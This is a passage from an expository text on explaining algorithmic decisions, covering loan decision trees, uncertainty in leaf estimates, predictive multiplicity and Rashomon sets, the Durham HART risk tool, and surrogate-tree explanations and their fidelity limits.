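The students were fictional and the model added up scores, so the result may not carry over to refused borrowers and decision trees. Ranked reasons suit an additive model because its weights are the same for everyone. The loan tree has no such ranking, since F has to change one fact and H has to change two. But refused borrowers can probably also use knowledge the institution lacks if they know about more than one route.

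With a tree, the lender can work out every route exactly by listing the applicant's contrasts (the smallest sets of facts whose change could alter the outcome). The lender could tell H by letter that approval requires any two of an adequate income, no arrears and two years in the job. This is good advice, but it reveals the entire model. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that want to protect their models to resist giving so many alternatives. They also discuss a proposal by Sandra Wachter and colleagues to treat advice as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. The lender would then have a good reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely.

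Advice that works may still hide the main reason for a refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old whose age counted most heavily against a loan. The bank could truthfully advise this person to have $50,000 less debt and earn $20,000 more a year. The applicant could act on this advice, but it would make the refusal look like the result of their finances and hide the role of their age, which they might want to challenge. Supporters of such advice reply that people need to know how to reverse decisions so they can plan their lives. A lender can meet both needs by giving the reasons for the refusal separately from the ways to change it.

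### How sure a leaf can be

A branch ends in a definite outcome even when the records behind it are mixed. Suppose the leaf on branch 4 holds 20 past borrowers, 12 of whom defaulted. The software reports a default rate of 60%, but 20 records cannot fix the rate so precisely. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

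where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of records and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 defaults in 20 records, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. For 120 in 200, it runs from 53% to 67%.

The lender's cut-off determines whether this matters. If the lender refuses applicants whenever most borrowers in their leaf defaulted, the 20 records leave the decision in doubt, because the true rate could easily be below 50%. If the lender uses the earlier cut-off of one in six, the whole interval lies above it, so the small leaf doesn't put the refusal in doubt.

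The interval is also too optimistic for a learned tree. It assumes that somebody chose the group before looking at the outcomes, whereas the program searches for groups whose outcomes look unusual. Imagine 20 separate groups of 20 borrowers, all with a true default rate of 40%. Any one group has a 5.7% chance of showing at least 12 defaults, but the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{20} \approx 0.69.$$

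A lender can get a fairer estimate by running held-back records through the finished tree and counting the defaults in each leaf.

Larger leaves give steadier estimates but group together people who are less alike. Cooper and colleagues faced the same trade-off with a method that estimates a patient's risk from the most similar past patients. With five neighbours, the estimate could only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, which is far too coarse when about 11% of patients die. They tried between ten and 800 neighbours, and 400 worked best.

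Estimating the rate of a rare outcome takes an even larger group. Nearly all of Cooper and colleagues' models had at most two deaths among the tenth of test patients they rated safest, about 435 people. For two deaths, the interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.7%. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classed as low-risk, so even this result could not show that the models met that standard.

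Lenders often have to decide on weak evidence, and a tree at least lets them print the number of cases in a leaf next to the outcome. But the CrowdFlower participants described earlier took almost no account of the number of cases behind a rule. "Between 39% and 78% of borrowers like you defaulted" would probably give applicants a better idea of the uncertainty than "12 out of 20".

### People on either side of a threshold

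A threshold can make a small difference look decisive. For example, two applicants have low incomes and no arrears, but one has been in the job for 23 months and the other for 24. The lender refuses the first and approves the second, and it treats the second the same as someone who has been in the job for 20 years.

Any rule that approves some people and refuses others on a gradual scale must treat some nearly identical applicants differently. Suppose a row of applicants differ only in their time in the job, each with one day more than the last. If the rule refuses the first and approves the last, two neighbours somewhere in the row must get different outcomes. A neural network with a cut-off score has the same problem, and so does a loan officer, although a tree makes the dividing line easier to see. The dividing line is therefore a poor objection to trees in particular.

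The threshold at a branch can also be misread. Lengerich and colleagues explain that clinics like round-number thresholds because they are easy to remember and apply consistently. Two common intensive-care scores use a threshold of 3.5 for creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. In one large set of hospital records, the risk of death peaked at that level and then fell as creatinine rose further. The researchers suspect that sicker patients were getting effective treatment that could also have helped people below the threshold. A tree trained on such records might also split at 3.5, and a reader could mistake the effect of an old clinical habit for a fact about the disease.

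Some of these effects have faded. In one hospital's records over three decades, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, but the jump at 80 remained.

Lengerich and colleagues place the best threshold for treatment where a patient's risk is the same with treatment as without it, so it hardly matters to patients near the threshold which side they fall on. At a well-placed cut-off in lending, approving and refusing are about equally good for the lender, but of two very similar applicants on either side of it, one gets the money and the other gets nothing.

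That gap is hardest to defend when the lender could have avoided it or cannot justify the cut-off. The lender might have offered the applicant with 23 months a smaller loan. If a cut-off of 20 months would have predicted default equally well, nothing in the records justifies refusing this person. A one-month error in the employment record should not decide the case either. No borrower near £836 in Sokol and Flach's example could reasonably accept that asking for £47 more would have made them a better risk.

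Gradual models reduce the jump in predicted risk. One of Cooper and colleagues' methods used a tree with soft splits, which could place a patient 73% in one group and 27% in another and combine the two predictions, so nearly identical patients would get nearly identical estimates. But each question in the finished tree was a formula with 41 numbers, so there was no short branch to read. A yes-or-no decision would also still need a cut-off.

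A lender could instead send cases near the cutoff to a person for review. The band of borderline cases has cutoffs too, but crossing one leads to a review rather than an automatic refusal. The review helps only if the reviewers judge these cases better than the tree does, and American Express UK's loan officers did not.

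## Different trees that fit the same records

A lender that justifies a refusal by pointing to a branch of a decision tree also needs a reason for using that tree, because other trees may fit its records just as well. Some of them reach the same decision as the lender's tree for every applicant and differ only in the order of their questions. Others would approve people whom the lender refused.

### Twelve trees for one rule

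The loan tree refuses anyone with at least two of three adverse facts: a low income, arrears, and under two years in the job. Any of the three questions can go at the root, and the other two can come in either order on each side of it, so $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ trees express the same rule. Each has six branches, and all 12 give the same decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant.

But the trees differ in the branch an applicant would read. D has an adequate income, arrears and a short time in the job. In eight of the 12 trees, the branch that leads to D's refusal includes the adequate income. H has a low income, arrears and a short time in the job. Four trees would refuse H for the income and the time in the job, four for the income and the arrears, and four for the arrears and the time in the job.

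A three-point score expresses this rule more simply and clearly than any of the 12 trees, although all of them are small and readable. The lender gives one point for each adverse fact and refuses anyone with two or more. A score has no first question for people to mistake for the most important one, and H can see at once that correcting a single fact won't be enough.

Trees that give the same outcome for every possible case are predictively equivalent. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of the questions can mislead analysts as well as applicants. Suppose a lender approves only people who have an adequate income and no arrears, and that each condition is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. A common measure of importance credits each feature with the fall in Gini impurity that its questions produce.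 The feature tested first gets 0.125 and the one tested second gets 0.25. Swapping the questions reverses the ranking without changing anybody's outcome.

Equivalent trees also differ in whether they give a decision when facts are missing. The loan tree tests income at its root, so it gives no decision on D if D's income is missing from the file. A tree that tests arrears first and then the job would still give a refusal.

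### The minimal formula

McTavish and colleagues get rid of the order by turning the tree into a logical formula. Their program writes each refusing branch as a list of conditions joined by AND, joins the lists with OR, and then simplifies. Two of the loan tree's refusing branches are "adequate income, arrears, short job" and "low income, short job". Anyone with arrears and a short job matches one or the other, whatever their income. The program therefore adds "arrears, short job" and deletes the longer list that contains it. Branches 4 and 6 combine in the same way, which gives:

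Refuse IF (low income AND short job) OR (low income AND arrears) OR (arrears AND short job).

The program does the same for the approving branches. All 12 loan trees reduce to the same pair of formulas, with no redundant conditions. A formula can also classify many cases with missing facts. When the researchers randomly deleted half the facts in four datasets, the formulas classified 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as people could have by following the branches.

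The researchers then counted how many near-optimal trees really differ. They scored each tree by its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf, limited the depth to three, and listed every tree that scored within 0.02 of the best. The table gives averages over five runs. A last question is pointless if both answers lead to the same outcome.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last questions | Trees that really differ |
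|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (new arrests) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Shopping coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On the COMPAS data, about five in six of the trees were duplicates.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, correct this method on two points. First, finding the shortest formula can take exponential time. They construct a series of trees in which each small increase in size at least doubles the number of minimal conditions the method has to generate. The standard software took about 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after almost 42 hours on one with 45 nodes.

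Second, a rule can have several equally short formulas. Unless the program always picks the same one, it may treat two equivalent trees as different. McTavish and colleagues require a consistent choice, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that nobody has proved the software guarantees it. This mistake could only make the figure of 2,135 too high.

Their own test compares each branch of one tree with every branch of the other that has a different outcome, and needs no formula. If a single case could follow both branches of any pair, the trees differ; otherwise they are equivalent. Two of the loan trees require 18 comparisons. In each one the branches contradict each other, for example because one requires arrears and the other requires no arrears, so the trees are equivalent. The running time is polynomial in the size of the trees, and comparing two trees of 1,203 nodes took 3.7 seconds.

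A lender can therefore find the duplicates easily. Choosing among them doesn't affect anyone's loan, and it doesn't have to affect the explanation either if the lender takes its reasons from the formula. The 2,135 trees that really differ are a harder problem.

### How one missing record can change the tree

In the earlier file of 100 borrowers, 40 defaulted, and a split on arrears reduced the impurity from 0.48 to 0.40, a gain of 0.080. Suppose the lender also records postcodes. One group of postcodes has 48 borrowers, of whom 29 defaulted, and the rest have 52, of whom 11 defaulted. The impurity after a split on postcode is

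$$0.48 \times 0.478 + 0.52 \times 0.334 \approx 0.403,$$

so the gain is 0.077. Arrears win by 0.003 and go at the root.

Postcode may then never appear in the tree. Suppose 44 of the 50 borrowers with arrears live in the high-default postcodes, so that the two features pick out mostly the same people. Three of the six borrowers with arrears who live elsewhere defaulted, as did two of the four without arrears who live in those postcodes. Once the tree has split on arrears, splitting again on postcode corrects no errors, and pruning would remove the second split. Breiman and his colleagues called this masking. Postcode predicts default almost as well as arrears do, but someone reading the tree would think it had nothing to do with default.

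Now suppose a clerk forgot to record the arrears of one borrower who defaulted. The group with arrears shrinks to 49 borrowers with 29 defaults, the other group grows to 51 with 11, and the gain for arrears falls to 0.071. Postcode now has the higher gain, so the tree splits on postcode and arrears become the masked feature.

Breiman also described instability, in which a small change in the training records can produce a very different tree. Greedy tree-building programs are especially prone to it because each question depends on the ones above it, so a change at the root can alter everything below.

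Even the best possible tree can change when a few records are removed. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found this when they removed 1% of the records from a survey about restaurant coupons. Trees that had done well on all the records usually still did well on the rest, so the change was mainly in which good tree ranked first. The researchers also prove that if $k$ of $n$ records are removed, the new best tree must already have scored within $2k/n$ of the old one, which is 0.02 when one borrower in 100 is removed.

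When trees nearly tie like this, the choice between them can decide who gets a loan. For example, one tree might ask only about arrears and refuse everyone who has them, while another asks only about postcode and refuses everyone in the high-default areas. Each makes 30 errors on the original file, so the error counts give the lender no reason to prefer either. The trees disagree about ten borrowers: the six with arrears who live outside those postcodes and the four without arrears who live in them. Each tree is right about five of the ten.

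### Listing the near-optimal trees

Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. For trees, Xin and colleagues define the Rashomon set of nearly best models with GOSDT's score $S(t)$. If $t^*$ is the best tree and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, then

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, t : S(t) \le (1+\epsilon)\, S(t^*) \,\}.$$

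With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, both one-question trees score 0.32. If no tree scores lower, a tolerance of 5% admits every tree that scores up to 0.336. Other definitions allow a fixed number of extra errors. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), a paper on auditing, measures the tolerance from any reference model that performs satisfactorily, so an auditor could start from the model that a lender uses.

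Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the whole set for sparse trees. It runs GOSDT to find the best score, calculates the limit, and then rules out trees in bulk much as GOSDT does, except that it keeps any tree that could still come within the limit, even if it cannot beat the best one. It can reject a tree before it is finished because some errors are unavoidable. If ten borrowers have identical records and four of them defaulted, every tree is wrong about at least four. An unfinished tree that already has three leaves and 31 certain errors cannot score below 0.34, which is over the limit, so the program discards it along with everything that could grow from it.

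The list can be too long to read. With a lower penalty per leaf and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS data gave $10^{12}$ trees. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces them in order of score, so a user can stop after the first thousand. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a faster method that approximates the set.

In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) introduced a search that doesn't require numerical features to be divided into ranges first. They found that coarse ranges can hide good trees, important features and people about whom the trees disagree. For example, a lender that considers only a two-year cut-off for time in the job would miss an equally accurate tree with a cut-off of 20 months. The exact search is slow. On a credit dataset with about 175,000 possible thresholds, it exceeded a limit of 100 hours or 128 gigabytes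 of memory, while an approximate version took about a minute.

### How often near-equal models disagree

Two models with the same error rate can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about a share $e$ of people, and both are wrong about a share $s$, they disagree about a share

$$d = 2(e - s).$$

The two one-question trees are each wrong about 30 of the 100 borrowers and share 25 of those errors, so they disagree about $2(30 - 25) = 10$ borrowers. If they shared no errors, they would disagree about 60. The error rate therefore sets an upper limit on disagreement, but the actual disagreement has to be measured.

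*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, across eight datasets, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from linear models with error rates within 1% of the best. The share can also differ by race. On data about violent reoffending, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used TreeFARMS to list more than two million trees for the COMPAS data. About 52% of people received conflicting predictions, but that figure counts a person even if only one tree predicts differently from the rest. The researchers therefore propose a conflict ratio, which is the share of models that give the less common prediction. It is 0 when all the models give the same prediction and 0.5 when they are evenly split. If one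 tree in a thousand would approve a rejected applicant, the ratio is 0.001, and the applicant has little reason to think that the lender's choice of tree mattered.

A lender can find most of the disputed cases with far fewer than two million trees. About 500 trees, trained with different settings and on resampled records, identified conflicts for 48% of the same people. Resampling made a large difference when Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases were decided by a coin toss. Ten thousand trees trained on a single sample badly underestimated the amount of conflict, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came close to the true amount.

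Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison after release. From records of past releases they built 78 scoring systems, which work like the three-point loan score but with more facts and different weights. All had error rates within one percentage point of the best the search found. Two systems chosen at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The weights varied widely, but the systems tended to be wrong about the same people, and most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

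This is good evidence that many different models can make mostly the same decisions. It may not carry over to trees, however, and the researchers kept only models in which progress in prison never raised the risk score and the gaps in error rates between groups were similar. Another model that performs about as well could also disagree where these 78 agreed. For roughly three people in ten, at least one of the 78 disagreed with the others, which is a lot when the prediction may affect their release.

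All these figures depend on how much worse a model can be and still count as a rival. Frohnapfel and colleagues set the tolerance at ten percentage points of accuracy in some of their experiments. A refused applicant has only a weak complaint about not being judged by a model that much less accurate.

A better guide is the difference that the test records can detect. If two trees disagree about 10% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about

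$$\sqrt{0.10 / 1000} = 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. A lead of half a point would then be no evidence that one tree is better.

### Why the choice of tree may be arbitrary

A new applicant might have arrears but live outside the high-default postcodes. The lender's arrears tree would refuse this applicant, while the postcode tree would approve them. The lender can show that the refusal follows from its tree, but its records contain no reason to use that tree instead of the other, and so no reason to refuse this applicant instead of approving them.

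Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this problem a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the phrase to lending and argues that an applicant in this position may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models give sharply different predictions for someone, none of them can make a meaningful decision about that person.

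Advice to applicants has the same weakness. Someone with arrears in a high-default postcode might clear the debt on the lender's advice and still be refused because the lender has switched to the postcode tree. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call the extra effort the applicant then needs the "cost of negative surprise". They found that recommending the smallest possible change made such surprises more likely. Advice that made applicants resemble people whom the lender typically approves required more effort at first but was more likely to still work when the model changed.

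The argument is strong for the ten borrowers in the example, because half of them defaulted and neither tree predicted which ones better than chance. It is weaker for someone who would be refused a loan under nearly every good tree. Agreement between trees does not prove that a decision is right, since both trees misclassified the same 25 people.

One reply is that any rule involves choice. A government might have equally good reasons to set the pension age at 66 or 67, and a person aged 66 has no special complaint if it chooses 67 and applies the rule to everyone. A lender that applies one tree to everyone likewise treats people with the same recorded facts alike. But a government chooses openly and can be asked to defend its decision, whereas the lender may not know that its tree was chosen by a margin of 0.003. The choice also matters more when every lender makes the same one, because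 the same people are then refused everywhere. If lenders used different, equally good trees, some of those people would have another chance.

### Choosing a tree openly

The lender can supply the missing reason by choosing between the trees openly. Xin and colleagues propose that programs find all the trees that are about equally good and let people choose among them. The lender might prefer the arrears tree because applicants can check their arrears and pay them off, while a postcode may stand in for ethnicity. Applicants can then dispute the lender's reason for using that tree.

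A list of good trees also makes it harder to claim that a feature is indispensable. If the lender says it needs postcodes, a regulator can look for a near-optimal tree that doesn't use them. Xin and colleagues calculated the range of each feature's importance across all the good trees. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree, so any accurate tree would have to use it, which a high score in one tree could not have established.

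A lender could also use this freedom to hide a bad motive. It could search through 2,135 trees for one that would have it refuse people it dislikes, and then defend that tree by its accuracy. The defense would be more convincing if the lender wrote down its criteria for choosing a tree before it saw who would be refused under each one.

One possible criterion is fairness between groups. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of the best for those with the smallest gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality. Among people released in 2019, whose records were not used in training, the largest gap fell to 5 points or less. The search probably accounts for only a little of this reduction, because their ordinary scoring system already had average gaps of 2.5 points for false alarms and 5.9 points for missed reoffenders, compared with 7.5 and 15.0 for the version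 of RisCanvi in use.

For people whose predicted risk still differed between models, Singh and Castillo tested a policy of using the model that gave the lowest risk. Compared with the ordinary scoring system, false alarms fell from 43% to 28% of those who did not reoffend, but missed cases rose from 17% to 31% of those who did. The researchers justify this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Each person's score also still comes from one readable model, whereas a majority vote would combine several.

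A lender could do the same by refusing only applicants whom both one-question trees would refuse. On the file of 100 borrowers, it would still make 30 errors. Compared with the arrears tree, it would turn away three fewer people who would have repaid and lend to three more who would default, so the lender would bear more of the losses caused by its uncertainty.

The more trees there are, the more lenient this policy becomes. With two million trees for the COMPAS data, it would class more than half of the people as low-risk, because at least one tree classes them that way. Frohnapfel and colleagues instead recommend that a person review cases with a high conflict ratio. An applicant would then get a review if the trees were evenly split, but not if only one tree in a thousand led to approval. Somebody would still have to set the threshold for review and justify it.

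## Rules extracted from models that are not readable

A lender can choose openly between decision trees only if it uses a tree to make its decisions. Many organisations make decisions with a model that nobody can read, then offer a readable rule as the explanation. That rule may be short, easy to follow and free of redundant conditions, but it can't justify a refusal that the model produced.

### A forest of 509 trees

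Between 2016 and 2021, police in Durham, in north-east England, used a model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) when deciding what to do with people they had arrested. It predicted whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only lesser offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Suspects rated moderate risk could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme, while those rated high risk could not. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, officers ran HART 22,265 times, on 12,200 people.

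HART was a random forest of 509 trees, grown from about 104,000 custody records with 34 facts in each, mostly about past offending. Each tree cast one vote, and the outcome with the most votes became the forecast. Urwin (2016) reports in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* that HART was right about 62.8% of custody cases from 2013, which its developers had not used to build it. About a third of its high-risk forecasts came true. The police had made the model cautious because they thought it worse to miss a dangerous suspect than to overestimate the risk from a harmless one.

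Urwin also gives the votes for nine of these cases. One person got 248 votes for high risk, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. HART would have rated this person high risk, although more than half of the trees voted for a lower rating. Police did not arrest them again in the next two years. Another person got 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so HART would have rated them low risk. Police later charged that person with arson and grievous bodily harm, but a court found them not guilty.

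As with any forest, no single branch explains the first forecast. Of the person's 509 branches, 248 ended in "high risk", and each of those counted as only one vote.

In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report that HART has more than 4.2 million decision points. They write that the police could publish them all, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. Just reading them, at one second each for eight hours a day, would take 146 days.

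In evidence to Parliament, Oswald and Urwin (*Written evidence*, 2017) argued that a police force should at least be able to explain the decision rules and how much each factor affects the outcome. Urwin's study of HART includes charts of how a suspect's age affects the forecast on average. These charts describe a tendency across thousands of suspects, so they don't show what decided the forecast for any one of them. HART was also advisory, and a custody officer could overrule it, so even a perfect explanation of the forecast would have left out the officer's part in the decision.

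### Training a tree to imitate another model

One apparent remedy is to train a single tree to imitate the forest. This is a surrogate tree, and the basic method, which *ReasonX* (2026) sets out in a few lines of code, has three steps:

1. Train the complicated model on past records as usual.
2. Run it on a set of cases and note its output for each one.
3. Train a tree on the same cases, with the model's outputs in place of what really happened.

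If the model would refuse a borrower who in fact repaid, the surrogate learns to refuse that borrower too. Its fidelity is therefore a separate matter from its accuracy. For $n$ test cases, a model $h$ and a surrogate $g$, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : g(x_i) = h(x_i) \,\}\big|.$$

The programs that search for optimal trees can also do the third step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that they need only the model's outputs as labels. The score is then the rate of disagreement with the model plus a penalty for each leaf, so somebody has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a smaller tree. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) offers the user several trees that balance fidelity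 and readability differently. For each tree, a logic solver checks that no other tree with similar scores is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The user can then see how much fidelity is lost by choosing a more readable tree, but still has to decide which tree to use.

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the 1990s to explain neural networks, added an important way to deal with the shortage of records as a tree grows. If a lender has 10,000 records and each question splits them evenly, only about 156 are left on each branch after six questions. TREPAN makes up new cases that fit the branch so far and has the model label them. The model can label any invented borrower, even though nobody can find out whether that borrower would have defaulted.

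TREPAN also grows its tree where this should improve fidelity most, at leaves that many cases reach and where the tree often disagrees with the model. Its questions can take the form "are at least two of these three things true?", and one such question would replace the whole loan tree. Some of the cases it invents may be unrealistic, though, and the tree may then use questions to imitate how the model treats kinds of people who don't exist.

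### Rules for a single decision

A tree small enough to read may imitate the model badly for some kinds of applicant. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that surrogates that imitate a model closely often become too complex to read, and that one surrogate for all cases can hide regions where the model behaves differently. Local methods try to explain only one decision at a time.

LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds a small surrogate tree to explain a model's decision about one applicant. It generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, including some whom the model approves and some whom it refuses. The model labels them, and LORE trains the tree on the results. The applicant's branch becomes the explanation, and nearby branches with the other outcome show what might change the decision. The rule holds only for similar applicants, and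 the applicant can't see how similar they must be.

Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same year, looks for a rule directly. It starts with few conditions and adds more until nearly all the sampled cases that fit the rule get the same output as the applicant. For an applicant $x$ and a set of conditions $A$, the requirement is

$$P\big(h(z) = h(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big) \ge \tau,$$

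where $z$ is a randomly varied case and $\tau$ is usually 0.95. A minimal sufficient reason has to guarantee the outcome in every case, so an anchor is a looser version of one.

Suppose a lender's model makes the same decisions as the loan tree, but nobody can inspect how it works. Applicant D, who has an adequate income, arrears and a short time in the job, asks why the lender refused. In the sample that Anchors draws, 96% of people with arrears also have a short time in the job. The model refuses all of those, so the rule "IF there are arrears, THEN refuse" passes the 95% test. But the rule is wrong for applicant C, who has arrears and gets the loan. D would not learn from it that two years in the job would have led to approval.

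If time in the job and income were spread evenly and independently in the sample, the model would refuse only 75% of people with arrears. The short rule would fail, and Anchors would have to add another condition. The explanation therefore depends on both the model and how the program varies the cases.

In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues used exact logic to check rules that Anchors and similar methods had produced to explain boosted trees. On most of the datasets, the great majority of the rules failed in at least one possible case. This test is stricter than the standard Anchors is meant to meet, and some of the failures may involve combinations of facts that never occur. But an applicant who reads "IF there are arrears, THEN refuse" will probably take it as a rule without exceptions.

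### Single trees that copy a forest exactly

Other methods extract rules from the trees inside an ensemble. A program called inTrees collects branches from a forest, measures how often each one applies and how often it is wrong, drops conditions that add little, and arranges the best rules in an ordered list. Although every rule comes from a branch of the forest, the list can give a different outcome from the forest because it uses the first rule that matches instead of a vote among hundreds of trees.

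Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, do away with the approximation. Their program converts a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible case. It first collects every threshold that any tree in the forest uses. Together, these divide the possible cases into boxes, and within a box all cases get the same votes. The program then works out how many questions are needed to separate boxes with different outcomes. If a region $R$ contains only one outcome, it needs none, so its depth is $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise, the program tries every threshold that would cut $R$ into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and takes the best:

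$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \big[\, 1 + \max\big(\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)\big) \big].$$

The loan tree makes exactly the same decisions as a small forest of three trees. Each tree in the forest has one question, about income, arrears or time in the job, and the majority vote decides. Both the forest and the six-leaf loan tree approve anyone with at least two favourable facts.

The copy grows quickly as the forest does. If an odd number $n$ of one-question trees vote, each on a different yes/no fact, any single tree that reproduces the vote needs at least

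$$\binom{n+1}{(n+1)/2}$$

leaves. That is 6 leaves for three trees, 252 for nine and 705,432 for 21. Real forests can do better than this because their trees share features and often agree.

Vidal and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most three questions per branch. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of the datasets and for all six.

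| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact copy with fewest leaves | Exact copy with shortest longest branch | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| All six | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

On the COMPAS and FICO data, the smallest single tree that exactly reproduced the forest had fewer leaves than the forest. For breast cancer, it had 890 leaves, too many for anyone to take in as a whole, though a patient could still follow one branch. The forests were also very small. HART had about 50 times as many trees, with more than 8,000 decision points in each on average. The time needed to find an exact copy rises exponentially with the number of features, and no known method can quickly confirm in every case that a tree matches an ensemble on all inputs.

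The last column gives the results after the researchers removed every question that had no training records on one side. Such questions only reproduce the forest's output for combinations of facts that nobody in the records had. The trees shrank from 567 leaves to 33 on average, with almost no change in accuracy. But a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to give a new applicant the same outcome as the forest. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree and the forest must have disagreed about some patients.

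### What a high fidelity score can hide

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate tree matches its output for 950 of the 1,000, a fidelity of 95%. If all 50 disagreements concern people the model refused, the surrogate would approve half of the refused applicants. The lender can't use the surrogate to tell those 50 people why they were refused, because their branches end in approval. A tree with a single leaf that approves everybody would have a fidelity of 90%.

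In general, if the model refuses a share $r$ of applicants, fidelity among those refused can be as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-F}{r}.$$

When the model refuses one applicant in ten, overall fidelity must be at least 99.5% to guarantee 95% fidelity among the refused. Measuring fidelity separately for refusals is simpler. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes researchers who report fidelity for each outcome when one outcome is much more common.

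Rudin argues that an explanation model that is right 90% of the time can't be trusted, because people don't know whether a given explanation is among the wrong ones. A lender can partly address this by running both models on each applicant and withholding the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. This check identifies the 50 people in the example for whom the models disagree, but leaves them without an explanation. For the other 50, it shows only that both models produced the same outcome, possibly for different reasons.

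Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups. If fidelity is 96% for 900 applicants from a majority and 86% for 100 from a minority, it is 95% overall. In 2022, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues checked four explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system, and found significant gaps in fidelity between groups. A lender whose explanations had such a gap would more often give members of one group a wrong account of why it refused them.

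A surrogate with high fidelity may also lack the accuracy advantage that justified using the complicated model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates matched the networks closely but did not reproduce their advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The same could happen with trees, although the experiment did not test them. If a lender's black box is two percentage points more accurate than a tree, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could miss the whole improvement.

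### Why short rules fit weighted sums badly

Some simple models are hard to imitate with a tree. Suppose a lender gives each applicant two scores between 0 and 1, $x$ for income and $y$ for savings, and approves the loan if $x + y$ is at least 1. On a chart of the two scores, the boundary between approval and refusal is a diagonal line. An ordinary tree tests one score at a time, so it can only approximate that line with horizontal and vertical steps.

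Divide the income scores into $k$ equal ranges and let the tree use one savings threshold in each, set where the diagonal crosses the middle of the range. In each range, the staircase and the diagonal enclose two small triangles, one where the tree wrongly refuses and one where it wrongly approves. Both have two sides of length $1/(2k)$, so each has an area of $1/(8k^2)$. If applicants are spread evenly over the chart, the total share that the tree misjudges is

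$$k \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Keeping the error to 2.5% takes ten steps, so the tree needs 19 questions and 20 leaves to approximate one addition. Halving the error doubles the number of steps. With a third score, dividing each of the first two into ten ranges would give up to 100 separate thresholds for the third.

All the mistakes are on applicants whose total is close to the cut-off, between 0.95 and 1.05. Just under 10% of applicants are in this range, and the ten-step tree is wrong about roughly a quarter of them. Its overall fidelity is 97.5%, but it is least reliable for the people who came closest to a different decision.

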